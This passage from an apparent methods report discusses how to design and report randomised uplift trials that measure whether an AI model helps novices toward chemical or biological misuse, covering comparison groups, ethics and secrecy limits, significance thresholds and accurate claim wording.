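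Using participants as stand-ins for attackers also limits what a study can claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns about studies that recruit a company's own employees, who may be more technically skilled than many attackers, or people with security clearance, who may know far more about the subject.

### Ethics review and secrecy

Ethics committees and security rules prohibit some conditions that researchers could otherwise create. In the Active Site trial, participants could leave at any time without losing pay for the hours they had worked. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a trial without these terms, so researchers can't force participants to be as persistent as a determined attacker. Researchers also can't let participants practise on dangerous materials, or hire a weapons specialist to coach the comparison group, even when the attacker in the threat model has such a coach.

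If M is unreleased, the developer may allow only its staff or people with clearance to use it. Everyone in the trial, including the comparison groups, then has to come from that pool. Otherwise some participants would have no chance of being assigned to M, and the difference between the groups would partly reflect who was eligible to use it.

Some good practices for ordinary trials are unsafe in a misuse study. Under the *Principles and Guidelines*, researchers should offer the comparison group AI access afterwards, for fairness, and publish their data and prompts. In the invented study, the developer could offer participants the public version of M once it is on sale, but not the version without safeguards. It also shouldn't publish the prompts that worked best. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a workable compromise, in which the developer leaves sensitive details out of the public report, shows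 them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body.

Secrecy can also hide the comparison condition from readers. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that developers' published reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week. Of the 16 studies discussed in their interviews, three were unlikely to be published. For the Active Site trial, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing and approved it. Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members make the kind of models the trial tested. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the design. A developer that commissions a trial could go further and agree to publication in the contract, before anyone knows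 the result.

### Whether the 2026 guidance includes a feasibility check

The interview study by Paskov and colleagues is the best account of the practical problems with these studies. It lists the choice of comparison group among the problems that the usual remedies don't adequately address. The experts interviewed propose that researchers describe the tool or way of working that AI displaces, choose a comparison that suits the decision the study will inform, and adopt standard comparison groups for common settings. These steps cover the first half of the procedure described here. None of the nine proposed solutions includes checking whether researchers can produce the comparison condition or whether an attacker could be in it.

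The timing of the interviews may help explain this, since they took place in July and August 2025, before METR reported that software developers were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company. An earlier version, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), came out in March as a working paper that RAND may not have formally edited or sent for peer review.

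The *Principles and Guidelines* are more detailed. Under guideline 25, researchers should "specify and justify" the comparison condition, which may be no tool, a placebo interface, another tool or standard practice. Other guidelines cover likely failures, pilots, monitoring of who uses AI, and rules for stopping. A team that followed all of them would probably notice a failing comparison group, but perhaps only after recruiting it. Guideline 25 mentions feasibility only for cases where researchers can't run a randomised trial. A team could run a good randomised trial and still describe its internet-only group as "the world without AI". The *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

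One of the guidelines could be harmful in a misuse study. It sets the significance level at 0.005 instead of 0.05, to prevent false claims about what AI can do. The groups of 435 and 75 would then have to grow to about 740 and 130. If the developer could afford only 75 people per group, its chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20% would fall from 80% to about 49%. A strict standard makes sense when a company wants to advertise its product's benefits, but in a misuse study it makes a dangerous model more likely to pass, because the study is more likely to miss a real uplift.

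*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which mainly covers benchmarks, comes closest to including a feasibility check. It says that a developer that reports a score without a human comparison should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and provide another point of reference. An uplift study could adapt this by stating, for each comparison group, who could be in that condition, what evidence supports this, and what the researchers will claim if they turn out to be wrong about it. This would take about a page and be most useful before recruitment starts.

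### What a report can claim

Suppose that participants who dropped out of the invented trial count as failures, and that the success rates are 18% with M (36 of 200), 9% with the open-weight model (18 of 200) and 5% with the internet only (4 of 75). Separately, M working alone produced an acceptable written plan in 12 of 20 attempts.

An appendix to the *Principles and Guidelines* gives examples of suitable wording. Researchers may write that assignment to AI caused a change of a stated size, with its confidence interval, but they shouldn't write that "AI causes improvement" without specifying the treatment, the estimand and the period. In a misuse study, the wording of comparisons also has to match the condition that researchers actually produced.

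| Comparison | The report may write | The report may not write |
|---|---|---|
| M and the open-weight model | "Access to M without safeguards raised novices' completion of this task within four weeks by 9 points (95% interval 2 to 16), compared with the best open-weight model on the starting date." | "M raises an attacker's chance of making a weapon by 9 points." |
| M and the internet-only group | "Access to M raised completion by about 13 points (5 to 20), compared with novices asked to work without AI." | "Holding M back would prevent 13 successes per 100 attempts." |
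| M and the tools of 2021 | "If today's internet-only group does between 3 points worse and 4 points better than people did in 2021, the uplift since 2021 is 10 to 17 points, before sampling error." | "M adds 13 points to what novices could do in 2021." |
| M and the previous model | "This trial did not compare M with our previous model." | "M is only a small step up from our previous model." |
| M working alone | "M produced an acceptable plan in 12 of 20 attempts without human help." | "A novice with M has a 60% chance of producing an acceptable plan." |

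The developer holds M back under the rule it set at the start, because the interval from 2 to 16 points doesn't exclude an advantage of 10. It may write that the trial could not rule out an advantage that large, but not that the trial showed one, since the estimate was 9 points and the true figure could be as low as 2.
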